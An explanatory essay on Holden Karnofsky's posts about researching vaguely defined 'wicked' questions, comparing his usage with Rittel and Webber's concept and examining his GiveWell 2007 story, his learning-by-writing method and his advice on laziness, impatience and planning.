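# Holden Karnofsky's "The Wicked Problem Experience": researching questions that have no clear goal

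## What Karnofsky means by a wicked problem, and the research method behind the post

*The Wicked Problem Experience* is a post that Holden Karnofsky published on his blog, Cold Takes, on 2 March 2022. It describes research in which someone sets out to answer a big, loosely worded question, such as which charity to give to or whether civilization is declining, and finds that the question keeps changing. Most of the post is a story from 2007, when Karnofsky was trying to write one page of a charity-rating website and couldn't work out what the page should claim. He mostly describes the difficulty and leaves the tips for a sequel. He mentions artificial intelligence once, listing as another example his research into whether AI could make this the most important century in human history.

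After Harvard, Karnofsky worked at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, where he met Elie Hassenfeld. In 2007 they founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors based on evidence and cost-effectiveness. According to the Wikipedia article *Holden Karnofsky*, he co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2014 and was its CEO and later co-CEO until 2023. He also served as its director of AI strategy. In 2025 he joined the AI company Anthropic. According to the Berkman Klein Center's profile of him, he works there on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary commitments on managing the risks of its models. He led the development of version 3.0, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and that he once advised, discloses on its page about him that he is married to Anthropic's president. He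 wrote the posts discussed here before he joined Anthropic.

*The Wicked Problem Experience* (2 March 2022) is the third in a run of four posts. The first, *Minimal-trust investigations* (23 November 2021), is about checking a claim for oneself instead of taking it from experts. The second, *Learning By Writing* (22 February 2022), sets out the procedure Karnofsky uses to do that. The fourth, *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems* (12 April 2022), contains most of the advice. The third post describes Karnofsky in some distress over writing a web page, and the first two give most of the reason he doesn't just write it.

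Karnofsky calls a problem wicked when it is vaguely defined, with "no clear goal for exactly what I'm trying to do" and no clear way of knowing when, or whether, he has done it. He gives two reasons why his own projects turn out like this. He could spend his life on any subtopic of a subtopic, so much of the work consists of deciding what to skip. He also has no stable rules for deciding that, because his idea of what the project is for keeps shifting. He uses the term broadly enough to say, in *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, that writing about any topic one is still learning about is "generally a wicked problem".

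### The older concept

The term "wicked problem" is about fifty years older than the post, and Karnofsky doesn't say where it came from. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber (1973) used it for public policy problems such as poverty, crime and where to run a freeway. They argued that planners could not solve these problems the way an engineer solves a well-specified one, which they called "tame". A chess problem is tame because everyone can agree on what the problem is and whether somebody has solved it. Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems, and Karnofsky's research questions have only some of them.

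| Rittel and Webber's property | Karnofsky's research questions |
|---|---|
| No definitive formulation | Shared: goal and scope change as he works |
| No stopping rule | Shared: any subtopic could take a lifetime |
| Answers are better or worse, not true or false | Partly: "which of these charities saves the most lives per dollar?" has a true answer, even if nobody can find it |
| No immediate or final test of an answer | Mostly shared: critics can find errors, but nothing certifies success |
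| Every attempt is one-shot and has lasting consequences | Not true of drafts; sometimes true of what people do with them |
| No complete list of possible answers | Shared: he can always reword the claim |
| Every problem is essentially unique | Partly: he expects the same working habits to carry over from charities to history |
| Every problem is a symptom of another | Hardly comes up: his questions break down into smaller ones |
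| How one explains the problem decides what counts as solving it | Shared in a way: the claim he writes down decides what he reads |
| The planner has no right to be wrong | Not shared: he expects to be wrong several times over |

The match is closest in the first two rows, which cover stopping and formulation. Rittel and Webber observed that planners stop for reasons outside the problem, such as running out of time, money or patience. Karnofsky's projects end in much the same way. Rittel and Webber also argued that the information needed to understand a wicked problem depends on how one plans to solve it, so nobody can gather all the facts before thinking about solutions. Karnofsky gives nearly the same reason for writing down an answer before he has read much.

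Conflicts of value are central to the 1973 paper but apply less to Karnofsky's questions. The paper argues that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity. People living in the path of a freeway and people who will drive on it disagree about what the problem is, and no amount of study will make them agree. Karnofsky's questions do contain value judgments. As he acknowledges in a footnote, whether life has got better depends on which measures of a good life one thinks matter most. But the people involved are an author, a colleague or two and some imagined readers, and nobody will lose a home because he picks one measure over another. In a comment on *Learning By Writing*, a reader named Marshall Ingwerson said Karnofsky passed too quickly over this choice. Ingwerson's example was Karnofsky's writing on whether the present can still produce a Beethoven,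 which requires first deciding what makes an artist great. Ingwerson suggested three criteria that could well give different answers: how deeply and widely the work resonates, how much fellow artists admire the craft, and how much others build on it. This seems to me a correct account of where the value judgments enter, or at least one that fits the footnote.

The two concepts differ most on irreversibility. For Rittel and Webber, every attempt at a wicked problem counts, because a city can't build a freeway to see how it works and then undo it. They contrast planners, who are responsible for the consequences of their actions, with scientists, who aren't blamed when a hypothesis they propose is refuted. Karnofsky's position is closer to the scientists'. A bad draft sets him back some weeks and hurts his self-respect a little. He can recover even from a published mistake. He reports that GiveWell's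 first recommendations were "actually pretty bad" and that none of those charities were still on the list a few years later.

Everything Karnofsky recommends depends on being able to redraft. Stating a view too early and replacing it when it fails is sensible if failure does little harm. It is much less sensible for someone running a policy, whose first attempt changes people's lives. His advice therefore applies to working out what to think about a wicked problem in the 1973 sense, but not to acting on the conclusion.

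Some philosophers would drop the word "wicked". In *The wicked, wicked problems*, Arrhenius and Roussos argue that the ten criteria are so vague that they can be read as covering every societal problem or almost none. They also call the contrast with tame science a caricature, because natural scientists too face problems that are hard to define and lack clear criteria for a solution. Karnofsky's thinner definition avoids part of this criticism, since he isn't claiming that social questions are beyond the reach of science. But their point about the natural sciences suggests that his predicament is less special than the label implies. Scientists do usually have a field, which he lacks. Someone writing an academic paper has a sense of how much evidence is enough, and has reviewers to say so. Karnofsky was asking where to donate, for an audience he couldn't describe, and some of the wickedness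 comes from his having no such standard rather than from the question itself.

### Minimal-trust investigations

Karnofsky could avoid much of the trouble by asking an expert, and he nearly always does. In *Minimal-trust investigations*, he estimates that 99% of what he believes rests on some form of trust. He brushes his teeth twice a day without having read a study on it, and he accepts the official climate forecasts mainly because of who is on each side and how they argue. He thinks this is reasonable and sees no real alternative. A minimal-trust investigation is the occasional exception, in which he suspends his trust in other people's judgment and studies a claim until he can keep up with the experts, at least on the narrow part he has studied.

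Karnofsky's worked example is the case for insecticide-treated bed nets, which he helped GiveWell examine in its early years. The usual, simple argument is that nets cost a few dollars each and save 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected, according to a Cochrane review (a systematic summary of medical trials, among the most respected of its kind). Karnofsky read the whole review and many of the trials behind it. Researchers in those trials had worked hard to make sure people used the nets, in some cases visiting daily or weekly, which charities handing out nets don't do. The most recent trial had ended in 2001. None had tested the long-lasting nets that charities were distributing by then, and mosquitoes might have become resistant to the insecticide since the trials.

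The team looked for data on how people use nets today, malaria rates and resistance, and visited distributions in person. Some people told them that malaria falls wherever nets arrive. When the team traced the evidence for this, they found that at least one set of malaria "data" consisted of estimates from a model that assumed nets reduce malaria, so it couldn't be used as evidence that they do. In the end, Karnofsky guessed that people used their nets as intended 60–80% of the time, about the same as in the trials, and that the conventional case was roughly right.

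Karnofsky says this was one of the investigations from which he learned the least, and that the process leaves far more doubt about most charitable programmes. In *Learning By Writing*, he admits that after all this work he ends up endorsing the conventional wisdom about half the time. Overturning it therefore can't be the main reason to do the work, and he gives two others. One is humility, since doing the work once shows how little a few talking points amount to. The other is learning whom to trust. He picks a small part of a subject, studies it thoroughly, looks for people who reason well about that part, and then trusts them on the rest. He recognises that a newcomer may misunderstand the small part for lack of context, so he looks for people who are thoughtful and responsive about it, whether or not they agree with him.

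The investigations are worth doing occasionally, in as many fields as one can manage. They almost inevitably produce wicked problems, because someone who isn't deferring to experts can't just stop where the experts stop and has to keep deciding how deeply to investigate.

### Learning by writing

The procedure in *Learning By Writing* is Karnofsky's way of making those decisions. It has eight steps:

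1. Pick a topic.
2. Read about it or discuss it, a little.
3. Write down and defend a hypothesis, however premature.
4. List the weaknesses in the case for it.
5. Choose one subquestion and read more about that.
6. Revise the claim, or switch sides.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 many times.
8. Show a draft to other people and use their criticism to keep repeating steps 3 to 6.

Karnofsky's main example is "Has life gotten better?", a question he had recently written a series about. When choosing a topic, he looks for a claim that might be true and would matter if it were. Here, the claim was that life has gotten gradually and consistently better throughout human history. He started by reading the relevant parts of the psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* and *Enlightenment Now*. He skipped the chapters on why things had improved and looked for critics who disputed that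 they had. Most of their criticism was about how peaceful hunter-gatherers were.

Then he wrote down his view that life had improved throughout history. The best data covered only the last few hundred years, but he argued that hunter-gatherers had been very violent, that there was no evidence the distant past was better, and that one should assume it fitted the same upward trend. He added apes, whose lives seemed horrible, as a further point on the trend line. (He never used the point about apes, because he didn't have the energy to deal with arguments about loving, peaceful bonobos.) The aim at this stage is to be bold and rebut every counterargument, which by his account "generally fails almost immediately".

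It failed here in three places. All his charts came from books whose authors might have chosen them selectively. He had only skimmed the critics on violence, and had found them hand-wavy. And violence was only one part of hunter-gatherers' lives, and Wikipedia's description of the other parts was rather rosy.

So Karnofsky reversed the claim. He now wrote that hunter-gatherers had got some important things right, including gender relations and mental health, that agriculture had destroyed this, and that humanity had been recovering ever since. People ought to study how to recreate the key features of those societies, he wrote, because this was more promising than just advancing science and technology. He wasn't persuaded of any of this when he wrote it. He was trying out the idea, and he went on to build the best case he could for hunter-gatherer life.

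He now thinks both versions are wrong. After several more rounds, he reached narrower, more hedged conclusions. The best available evidence suggests that gender relations before agriculture were bad, but it is far from conclusive, and the comparison with today is especially unclear. Violence among hunter-gatherers was high, as Pinker says, but it probably got worse after agriculture and fell later, at a time nobody can date with much confidence. Karnofsky gave up on drawing a trend line for the long period between the hunter-gatherers and the last few centuries. He recalls that he called the years 0 to 1000 a "mystery" and argued against being confident in any of the tempting stories about them.

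Karnofsky writes before reading both sides thoroughly because he thinks there is too much to read. "Has life gotten better?" splits into whether some measure X improved over some period Y, for a great many Xs and Ys, and each pair has its own literature. Someone who tried to understand every sub-debate before forming a view would never finish. Writing down a claim lets a researcher see which sub-debates matter. Once Karnofsky had written that a huge number of charts show improvement over the last few hundred years, he could see that weeks spent on any one chart would hardly affect the claim, but that going further back in time or finding a different collection of charts might overturn it. He also finds that he remembers more this way, which is plausible, though his only evidence is his own experience.

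Karnofsky's method seems prone to confirmation bias, because he writes down an answer first and then uses it to choose what to read. Steps 4 and 6 are his defence against this. He looks for the reading most likely to change his mind, and he marks every claim for which he hasn't made a serious attempt to look at both sides. When he feels uneasy arguing one position, he argues the opposite, because he makes more progress by noticing how he reacts to the best case for each than by trying to be even-handed from the start. He doesn't claim to be especially good at this, and says it is hard even to notice when his hypothesis has changed.

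The hunter-gatherer case is decent evidence that switching sides can work, since Karnofsky changed his view and, on violence, ended up disagreeing with the book he had started from. But it is a single case, which he chose to illustrate his own method and wrote up after the series was finished. Switching sides also protects only against leaning towards yes or no, and does less about bias in choosing what to argue over. Hunter-gatherers entered the project because the first critics he found happened to discuss them, and they remained central after he had reversed his view. Someone who began with different critics might have spent those weeks on medieval peasants instead.

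Karnofsky says that the steps people traditionally find hard are 4 and 6, spotting holes in an argument and giving up a position. Step 3 is hard in a different way. After reading, he feels that he knows what he thinks, but when he starts to write he finds that he doesn't. *The Wicked Problem Experience* focuses on steps 3 and 6, stating a claim and searching for a new one when it fails, which he calls hypothesis rearticulation. The claim he couldn't put into writing in 2007 was about what GiveWell's own recommendations meant.

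## Claims that are too strong or too weak: the GiveWell example

Hypothesis rearticulation is hard because most of the replacement claims Karnofsky can think of are too strong or too weak. Examining the strong ones properly would take too much work, and the weak ones aren't interesting enough to be worth examining. He wants a claim that is coherent, would be important if true, and is "maybe something I can argue for". The "maybe" means he doesn't need the evidence yet, only some prospect of finding it. The last two conditions usually conflict, because trivial claims are easier to defend.

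### The page he couldn't write

In 2007, GiveWell invited charities to apply for grants of $25,000, on the condition that it could publish what they sent. Karnofsky and Hassenfeld went through the applications and chose Population Services International (PSI), which sells subsidised condoms and mosquito nets, as their favourite for saving lives in Africa. They then had to write up their recommendations. One morning Karnofsky told Hassenfeld that he would write a page on what the recommendations did and didn't mean. It would explain that GiveWell was only trying to say which charities were the most cost-effective, not to evaluate every charity in the world. Hassenfeld thought that sounded helpful.

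Karnofsky began to write that GiveWell's research aimed to identify the charity that saves the most lives per dollar, then realized that it hadn't identified one. GiveWell had no idea how its charities compared with cancer research, for instance, which it had left out of scope. He narrowed the claim to "demonstrated" lives saved, then to charities that could "prove rigorously" what they had done, and checked this against GiveWell's own page on PSI. PSI's staff had carried out every study GiveWell had seen. The sales figures and surveys were inconclusive, and PSI might simply have been undercutting other sellers, so that people paid less for things they would have bought anyway. GiveWell was less confident in its understanding of PSI than of the two charities it ranked lower. It had ranked PSI first for cost-effectiveness, but PSI probably wasn't the most cost-effective charity it had looked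 at.

Karnofsky decided that he had been writing from wishful thinking, so he tried writing only the bare facts. He wrote that GiveWell had made a "completely arbitrary" choice to focus on saving lives in Africa. It had emailed 107 organisations, heard back from 59, picked 12 finalists and liked PSI best. He added that the best charities probably weren't the ones spending hours applying to an unknown funder for $25,000, and that the ranking was "an arbitrary, largely aesthetic judgment". He then couldn't see why anyone would want the result of GiveWell's year of work.

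After sleep and time away, Karnofsky found a third version of the claim. GiveWell's top charities were the ones with "verifiable, demonstrated" impact and room for more funding, and GiveWell ranked them by estimated cost-effectiveness. Donors would care about this claim, and it set the top charities apart from the rest, though he knew this was partly because those charities had answered GiveWell's emails and others hadn't.

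### Forty-eight websites

That bothered him, because 48 of the 107 organisations hadn't applied, and any of them might have had good evidence on its website. He could defend the claim if he established that none did, so he started looking. The post gives enough figures to work out how long the job should have taken at each stage.

| When | Charities done | Charities left | Latest pace | Time left at that pace |
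|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first hour | 6 | 42 | 6 an hour | 7 hours |
| After two more weeks | 16 | 32 | 5 a week | over 6 weeks |
| After a further week's sprint | about 29 | about 19 | about 13 a week | about a week and a half |

Karnofsky's first forecast was wrong because the first six websites he checked had nothing useful on them, and he could establish that in about ten minutes each. The next charity worked on water, and its site had a map of its wells and references to academic work on whether wells save lives. He had to decide whether this counted as good evidence, and ended up reading about wells, iron supplements and community health workers. Assuming a 40-hour week, the next ten charities took about eight hours each, 48 times as long as each of the first six. The length of the job depended on how many charities had something to read, and the first six were a poor guide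 to that. He also hadn't settled what would count as good evidence, so he was working out the standard as he applied it.

By the last row, he could have finished in about ten more days at the same pace, but he lost faith in the claim. He was an amateur deciding that PSI's surveys were proof of impact and the literature on wells wasn't, and he couldn't see why donors or global health professionals should care what he thought.

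### His diagnosis

Karnofsky thinks the trouble began because he and Hassenfeld understood each other so easily. They shared premises that outsiders didn't, so a claim that worked in conversation failed when he wrote it for strangers. When a reader might reject a premise, he can argue for it, which is often a huge amount of extra work. He can weaken the claim until it no longer needs the premise, but that tends to leave him feeling that he has achieved nothing. Or he can reframe the exercise so that the premise doesn't come up, which he calls the right answer "more often than one would think". Searching the 48 websites was a way of arguing for the premise. He now thinks he should have avoided the premise, and that rephrasing one sentence could have saved him weeks, though he says reframing isn't always the answer.

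While writing, Karnofsky also discovered missing steps he hadn't known about. When he expected only to write something down, he found several more jobs to do, or ended up playing the video game Super Meat Boy for long stretches.

Karnofsky was also an amateur writing about a subject with an established literature. He reckons that on any narrow point, a hundred people each knew a hundred times as much as he did. He believed he had something to add, but often couldn't say exactly what. GiveWell's *FAQ* on its qualifications, an early blog post, has a decent answer. The founders were donors, not health or education experts, and didn't pretend otherwise. They had worked through a decision that every donor faces and were sharing what they understood with other non-experts. That claim is modest but not too weak, because few donors have time to work through the decision themselves.

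He also had no reviewers or mentors to stop him. A doctoral student who planned to read 48 websites could have asked a supervisor whether it was worth doing. Karnofsky was still deciding what his question was while he tried to answer it, so he couldn't tell necessary work from useless work. People did read the site once it was published, though he had feared that literally no one would. GiveWell's *Year 1*, its review of the period up to April 2008, records about 94,000 visitors, half of them in the last twelve days of December, when several newspapers and broadcasters covered the project. But hardly anyone criticised the reasoning, and the discussion forum went practically unused.

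### The story and GiveWell's own pages

Karnofsky warns that he reconstructed the episode from memory and that his account is "probably not literally accurate". GiveWell published a lot at the time, so readers can check much of it.

The numbers are right. GiveWell's *Overview of Applicants (Round 1)* gives the same 107 invitations, 59 applications and 48 organisations that didn't apply. However, these figures cover two causes, saving lives in Africa and reducing poverty there, while the 12 finalists are for saving lives only.

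The sentences Karnofsky quotes about PSI are also real, but he leaves out their context. In the same review, GiveWell said its worries about internal studies and unproven effects applied to all its other finalists too. GiveWell was also "far more confident in PSI" than in any other organisation approaching PSI's size and complexity. The full review is much less discouraging than the excerpts.

The self-deprecating version is inaccurate as well as dull. GiveWell had published reasons for choosing Africa, including that charities are easier to compare within one region and that few of them had mandates for anything narrower. It also had reasons for choosing PSI. On the day of their phone call, PSI sent an overview of its work worldwide, which GiveWell took as a sign that PSI kept track of what it was doing. "Aesthetic" is closer to the truth than "arbitrary", since GiveWell conceded in 2008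 that it had chosen winners "based largely on intuitive arguments", though better-informed ones. Karnofsky overcorrected when he wrote this version, which he introduces as "just the real situation".

The third version doesn't quite fit what GiveWell did either. GiveWell's *Overview* of the cause ranked Partners in Health, which runs hospitals and clinics in poor rural areas, second, with a very rough estimate of $3,500 per life saved. The estimate for child survival programmes run by several other charities was about $1,000. GiveWell passed over those charities because it knew little about their other work, and it acknowledged that some finalists could probably make a donation go further. Cost-effectiveness was therefore only one of several considerations in the ranking.

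The claim GiveWell published on that page was simpler than any of the drafts in the story. GiveWell said it had examined the evidence of 59 organisations and was recommending "the 3 that best demonstrated this quality", meaning the ability to save lives reliably and cheaply. It made no claim there about the 48 others, so nobody had to read their websites.

The search would have been a poor test anyway. PSI won mainly because of its reports on its activities around the world, which GiveWell noted it could get only from PSI's staff. The same was true of the main evidence for the other two recommended charities. If PSI had ignored the invitation, Karnofsky would have found some useful studies on its website but missed those reports. Reading the 48 websites could have shown that those charities hadn't published good evidence, but some might still have had it internally.

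### Honest narrowing and hidden filters

The third version is also where rearticulation looks most like cheating. Karnofsky started with charities that had answered an email and then done well, and looked for an attractive description that fit them. This is similar to picking a hypothesis to match results you have already seen. A donor who reads that these are the charities with demonstrated impact will assume that GiveWell checked the others and found that they fell short.

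Some of this suspicion is unfair to GiveWell, because it had chosen the criterion before it had any applicants. Its start-up plan promised grants to charities with the "most proven, effective, scalable approaches". In *Finals*, a September 2007 post on GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky wrote that the first round was mainly about which charities could demonstrate their effectiveness with facts. So the idea he remembers reaching after giving up and going to sleep had been GiveWell's stated test for months. Perhaps he had stopped thinking about it, or perhaps he remembers the story as neater than it was.

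Choosing the criterion in advance doesn't fix the bias in who applied. Across its five causes, GiveWell had marked 33 charities beforehand as ones it particularly hoped to hear from. Two-thirds of them (22) applied, compared with 55% of all the charities invited, and GiveWell concluded that the turnout wasn't biased against better-suited charities. This is only weak evidence. GiveWell had marked those charities for their reputations or mission statements, but it had set out to judge charities by their results because it thought most donors used the wrong criteria. Of the 39 non-applicants that gave a substantive reason, seven mentioned the size of the grant. The rest mostly said that they didn't fit GiveWell's priorities or that they didn't have the staff to fill in the form, and an excellent charity could easily be short of staff.

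The selection had also started before the 107 invitations. GiveWell had asked 359 international charities to complete a short survey, and most of its invitations went to the 123 that did. Even a complete search of the 48 websites would have left out more than 200 charities that never returned the survey. The selection continued after the first round, when two of the 12 finalists for saving lives withdrew and four declined to fill in the second application, though those four sent some materials.

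GiveWell could do little about most of this in its first year, but it could control the wording. "The three that best demonstrated this, out of 59 applicants" shows donors how the group was chosen, which "the charities with verifiable, demonstrated impact" doesn't, even if it is true. One way to test a reworded claim is to ask whether readers would act differently if they knew how the author had arrived at the group. Knowing this wouldn't affect a donor choosing between PSI and Partners in Health, but it might well affect one thinking of dropping a charity that had never replied to GiveWell.

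GiveWell later made a mistake of this kind in a 2009 blog post called *Celebrated Charities that We Don't Recommend*. On its page of past mistakes, GiveWell says the post's summaries made it sound confident that the charities weren't doing good work, when it didn't have the information to be confident either way.

Careful wording can also get lost when other people repeat a claim. The *Overview* calls a donation to PSI the best way GiveWell knows of to save lives in Africa. In February 2008, less than three months after the site went up, the philosopher Peter Singer, a prominent supporter, wrote about GiveWell in a column in the Taipei Times (2008). He explained that charities had applied for grants, but he introduced the results as a report on "which groups are most effective" at saving or transforming lives in Africa, with PSI at the top. That is roughly the claim Karnofsky had abandoned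 as too strong.

### Is finding good charities a wicked problem?

In 2008 GiveWell gave its first-year research a B+ and rated the value it had added on saving lives in Africa as high. Karnofsky's later judgement, "pretty bad", is harsher. By his account, GiveWell had dropped the charities and most of the 2007 method by the time it began moving large sums a few years later. Visitors to the first website gave about $35,000 to its recommended charities by the end of April 2008. In late 2011 GiveWell made the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, its top charity. In *Change in Against Malaria Foundation recommendation status (room-for-more-funding-related)*, GiveWell puts the resulting donations at $10.6 million in about two years.

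One reader of *The Wicked Problem Experience* wondered whether GiveWell's first year had needed to be so hard, though the reader called this a provocative take and didn't really endorse it. On this view, finding good global health charities isn't a wicked problem, because one can read the existing research on global health priorities, use rules of thumb to pick the best interventions, find charities that carry them out, and see which could do more with more money. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, had supposedly used this method to find the Against Malaria Foundation independently and much faster. Singer's recommendations, made after fairly limited research, seemed not much worse than GiveWell's. The reader also suggested some answers to this challenge, including that GiveWell had much better grounds for its choice and that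 the post's description applies more strongly to fields like AI forecasting.

The person who replied disputed the history. As they understood it, Giving What We Can had based its recommendation of the Against Malaria Foundation on GiveWell's, and Singer generally hadn't recommended GiveWell's top charities until GiveWell did. They did think Giving What We Can had recommended the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative before GiveWell did. They also agreed that a quick method often gets a researcher part of the way to an answer, but argued that as more money depends on the answer, the details matter more and a quick method is easier to game.

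Singer's 2008 column partly supports the reply, since it gave GiveWell's ranking. It is harder to establish who recommended the Against Malaria Foundation first. Giving What We Can was certainly using its own judgement by the end of 2013, when GiveWell took the charity off its list. Giving What We Can explained in *Why we continue to recommend the Against Malaria Foundation* (2013) that it had spoken to both GiveWell and the charity, and was keeping the charity on its own list.

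GiveWell's reason for the removal is good evidence that details matter. The Against Malaria Foundation still held most of the $10.6 million because it hadn't managed to finalise a net distribution large enough to spend it on. Even after years of practice, GiveWell had got the last step of the quick recipe wrong, which was to see which charity could do more with more money.

The objection is stronger against the GiveWell of 2007. A history of GiveWell's approach on Coefficient Giving's website calls the first year "highly passive", because GiveWell had invited applications from all sorts of charities and waited to see who made a convincing case. GiveWell lists its reliance on open-ended applications among its mistakes. Its later process was close to the reader's recipe. GiveWell began with independent research to find promising approaches, used rules of thumb to pick out charities, and then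 sent them specific questions. If it had worked this way in 2007, it would have had a reason for leaving most charities out, and Karnofsky would have had less need to worry about the 48.

GiveWell seems to have learned this from the year that went badly. It had hoped that applicants would point it to the most relevant research. In 2008 it reported that they mostly hadn't, and that it had found much of its most useful information through its own searches. The problem became much less wicked once GiveWell knew where to start, which it didn't when Karnofsky began writing his page.

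## The advice: laziness, impatience, hubris and self-preservation

Karnofsky wrote *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems* for people who are too thorough. They hold themselves to deadlines they made up and try to be rigorous about every subtopic, which he thinks can drive a person nuts when the question has no natural end. He borrows laziness, impatience and hubris from Larry Wall, the creator of the programming language Perl, who called them the virtues of a good programmer. Karnofsky adds self-preservation.

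At the end of the post, Karnofsky says the advice is only for researchers who are already open-minded and self-critical, work hard to understand the strongest arguments on both sides, and are open about their reasoning. He thinks the vast majority of people who "investigate" important questions don't do this. They write down something they already believe, cite a bit of evidence they haven't looked at carefully, and publish. He would give the average person very different tips. But readers have to decide for themselves which group they belong to, and advice to be lazy will appeal to careless researchers at least as much as to careful ones.

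### Laziness

The lazy way to deal with a hard question is to leave it unresolved, either by changing the thesis so that the question no longer matters, as Karnofsky eventually did with GiveWell's recommendations, or by writing the question down for later. Every GiveWell report used to end with a big section called "Questions for further investigation". When the team got stuck on something, such as whether paying for bed nets makes a government spend less on them, Karnofsky would ask whether they'd rather spend another 100 hours on it or write a few sentences with their best guess and move on. He also imagines a character called Gingi, who doesn't care about anything, and asks how Gingi would handle the problem and how bad that would be.

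The bed net question shows the risk in this. If governments do cut their own spending, a donation buys fewer extra nets than it appears to. Donors were relying on GiveWell's guess in the meantime, though they could at least see that it was a guess. Karnofsky says that spending the 100 hours was sometimes the right choice, and that GiveWell got to nearly all of the questions over the years.

He is also lazy about standards, aiming for the least rigour that would still make something the best available answer to the question. He doesn't apply this strictly, and will often say that an objection doesn't need a thorough answer but that the team should give one if it's quick. He admits that this makes his standard shift and can make him frustrating to work with. The standard can also be very low. GiveWell's 2007 recommendations were poor, but they may well have met it, since few others were publishing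 any.

### How hard is it to show that the answer is wrong?

Karnofsky judges how rigorous a piece of work is by how many hours a critic would need to show that its conclusion is significantly off in a particular direction, or far less robust than the writer claims. The number of hours depends on the critic.

| Measure | Minimum hours needed by | Karnofsky's estimate for GiveWell |
|---|---|---|
| A-hardness | Anyone in the world | Over 100 hours by 2022 |
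| B-hardness | Anyone who isn't very hard to reach, including people who know the topic well | None given |
| C-hardness | A reasonably smart critic who isn't very informed and is looking for flaws alone | At least 10 hours or so when donors began to be satisfied |

A-hardness can't be higher than the other two, since "anyone in the world" includes the other critics. So if GiveWell's A-hardness was over 100 hours in 2022, its C-hardness was too, and an outsider would have needed perhaps ten times as long as in the earlier period to find a serious flaw.

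Karnofsky supports the earlier figure by noting that GiveWell's staff could get through an hour of donors' questions. They could show that they had thought harder about each question than the person asking, and that a better answer would take them significant time, say 10 to 100 hours or more. He seems to recall that GiveWell became much more successful then, for instance at keeping its donors. But an hour of donors' questions is a much weaker test than ten hours of someone hunting for mistakes. Donors may also have stayed for other reasons, since GiveWell had changed its charities and most of its method by then.

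A conclusion can be hard to refute and still be wrong. In 2011, a critic would have struggled to show that the Against Malaria Foundation was going to have trouble spending its donations. Some questions, perhaps including what the quality of life was in the year 500, have so little evidence that nobody can refute any answer.

Writers can also raise the score without improving the work. If a report is long and confusing, a critic might need ten hours just to work out how the calculations fit together. Writing clearly and publishing every source lowers the score, because mistakes become easier to find. Hedging raises it, because a critic can't accuse a writer who claims very little of overclaiming. Karnofsky notes that when a report doesn't claim much rigour, the critic often has to show that the evidence is basically noise. A report that concludes nobody knows the answer is even harder to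 refute. The measure therefore works only alongside Karnofsky's other requirements, which are that the writer is open about the reasoning and the claim is worth making.

Hardness is still a sensible measure for questions whose answers nobody can check directly. It gives a researcher some idea of when to stop, which a demand for proof doesn't. One graduate student on LessWrong adopted it as a rule of thumb, planning to call a first project done once a reasonably smart person would need about ten hours to find a substantial flaw. High hardness is better evidence that a conclusion is true when capable people have actually looked for flaws. Hardly anyone did in GiveWell's first year, so any estimate of that work's hardness would have been a guess.

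### Impatience

Karnofsky wants researchers to interrupt themselves, because rethinking the goal is one of the most productive things they can do. Ideally they keep telling someone who does similar work, often their manager, when an argument isn't coming out well, when they're thinking of investigating a point deeply, or even when they dread the next section without knowing why. The other person is less attached to the original plan and more likely to ask how long this sort of thing usually takes. For Karnofsky this person was Hassenfeld. He estimates that he ended up working about three times as thoroughly as Hassenfeld wanted and a third as thoroughly as he himself had first wanted.

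The second practice is to work from a complete outline. As early as possible, the researcher writes down the claims the piece will make, the type of evidence that will support each one, and the conclusion that follows. Someone else then says whether the piece would be valuable if every part held up. When a part fails, the researcher returns to the outline before investigating further and asks whether the new plan as a whole looks good. Karnofsky says he should have done this when he was searching through the 48 charities. The graduate student found this the most actionable tip in the post and was eager to try it with PhD advisors.

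Two more tips come from Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Karnofsky's at Open Philanthropy. One is to avoid flow, the pleasant state of complete absorption in a task, because someone absorbed in a plan won't notice that it has stopped making sense. The other is never to leave "[to do]" at a difficult point in a draft. The placeholder leaves a job of unknown size, which makes it harder to tell how much work remains, and it may hide a point that turns out to be indefensible after other parts depend on it. The writer should instead put down the shortest version of what they currently believe. If they reread the draft and don't notice a need for more, they can leave it.

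One disadvantage of a rough version is that it looks finished, whereas "[To do]" shows readers that something is missing. Karnofsky's habit in *Learning By Writing* of marking the claims he hasn't properly examined would solve this, if the writer remembers to mark them in the rough version.

The advice about flow probably applies only until the claim is settled. Karnofsky says he often drafts a 15-page document in about 11 hours. He spends five hours failing to write anything, two writing the first page, and four writing the other 14 pages. Interrupting him during those last four hours would presumably do more harm than good.

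### Forecasting the finish

Karnofsky also advises researchers to keep asking when they would finish the project if they treated every remaining section as thoroughly as the finished ones. He says people often examine the first two or three subquestions very closely without noticing that the whole project would take years at that rate.

The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go as planned, despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. The 33 who finished while the researchers were still keeping records had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than half of the students finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. When another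 group thought aloud while making predictions, 71% of their thoughts were about their plans for the task and only 7% were about past experience.

Two further studies are closer to what Karnofsky recommends. In the first, students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. One group predicted when they would finish without prompting. A second group first recalled when they had finished similar assignments, and a third also had to describe how this assignment could follow the same pattern. In the second study, Buehler and colleagues gave outside observers information about the students in the first group and asked them to predict when those students would finish.

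| Who made the prediction | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error, early or late | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with no prompting | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Students who recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Students who also linked them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |
| Outside observers | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 66–71% |

Remembering the past hardly helped. Linking it to the present task removed the optimism, but individual predictions were just as far off as before, because predictions that were too late now balanced those that were too early. The observers behaved much as Karnofsky expects an outsider to. Nearly half mentioned the student's past record, compared with 2% of the students, but they were too pessimistic and no more accurate.

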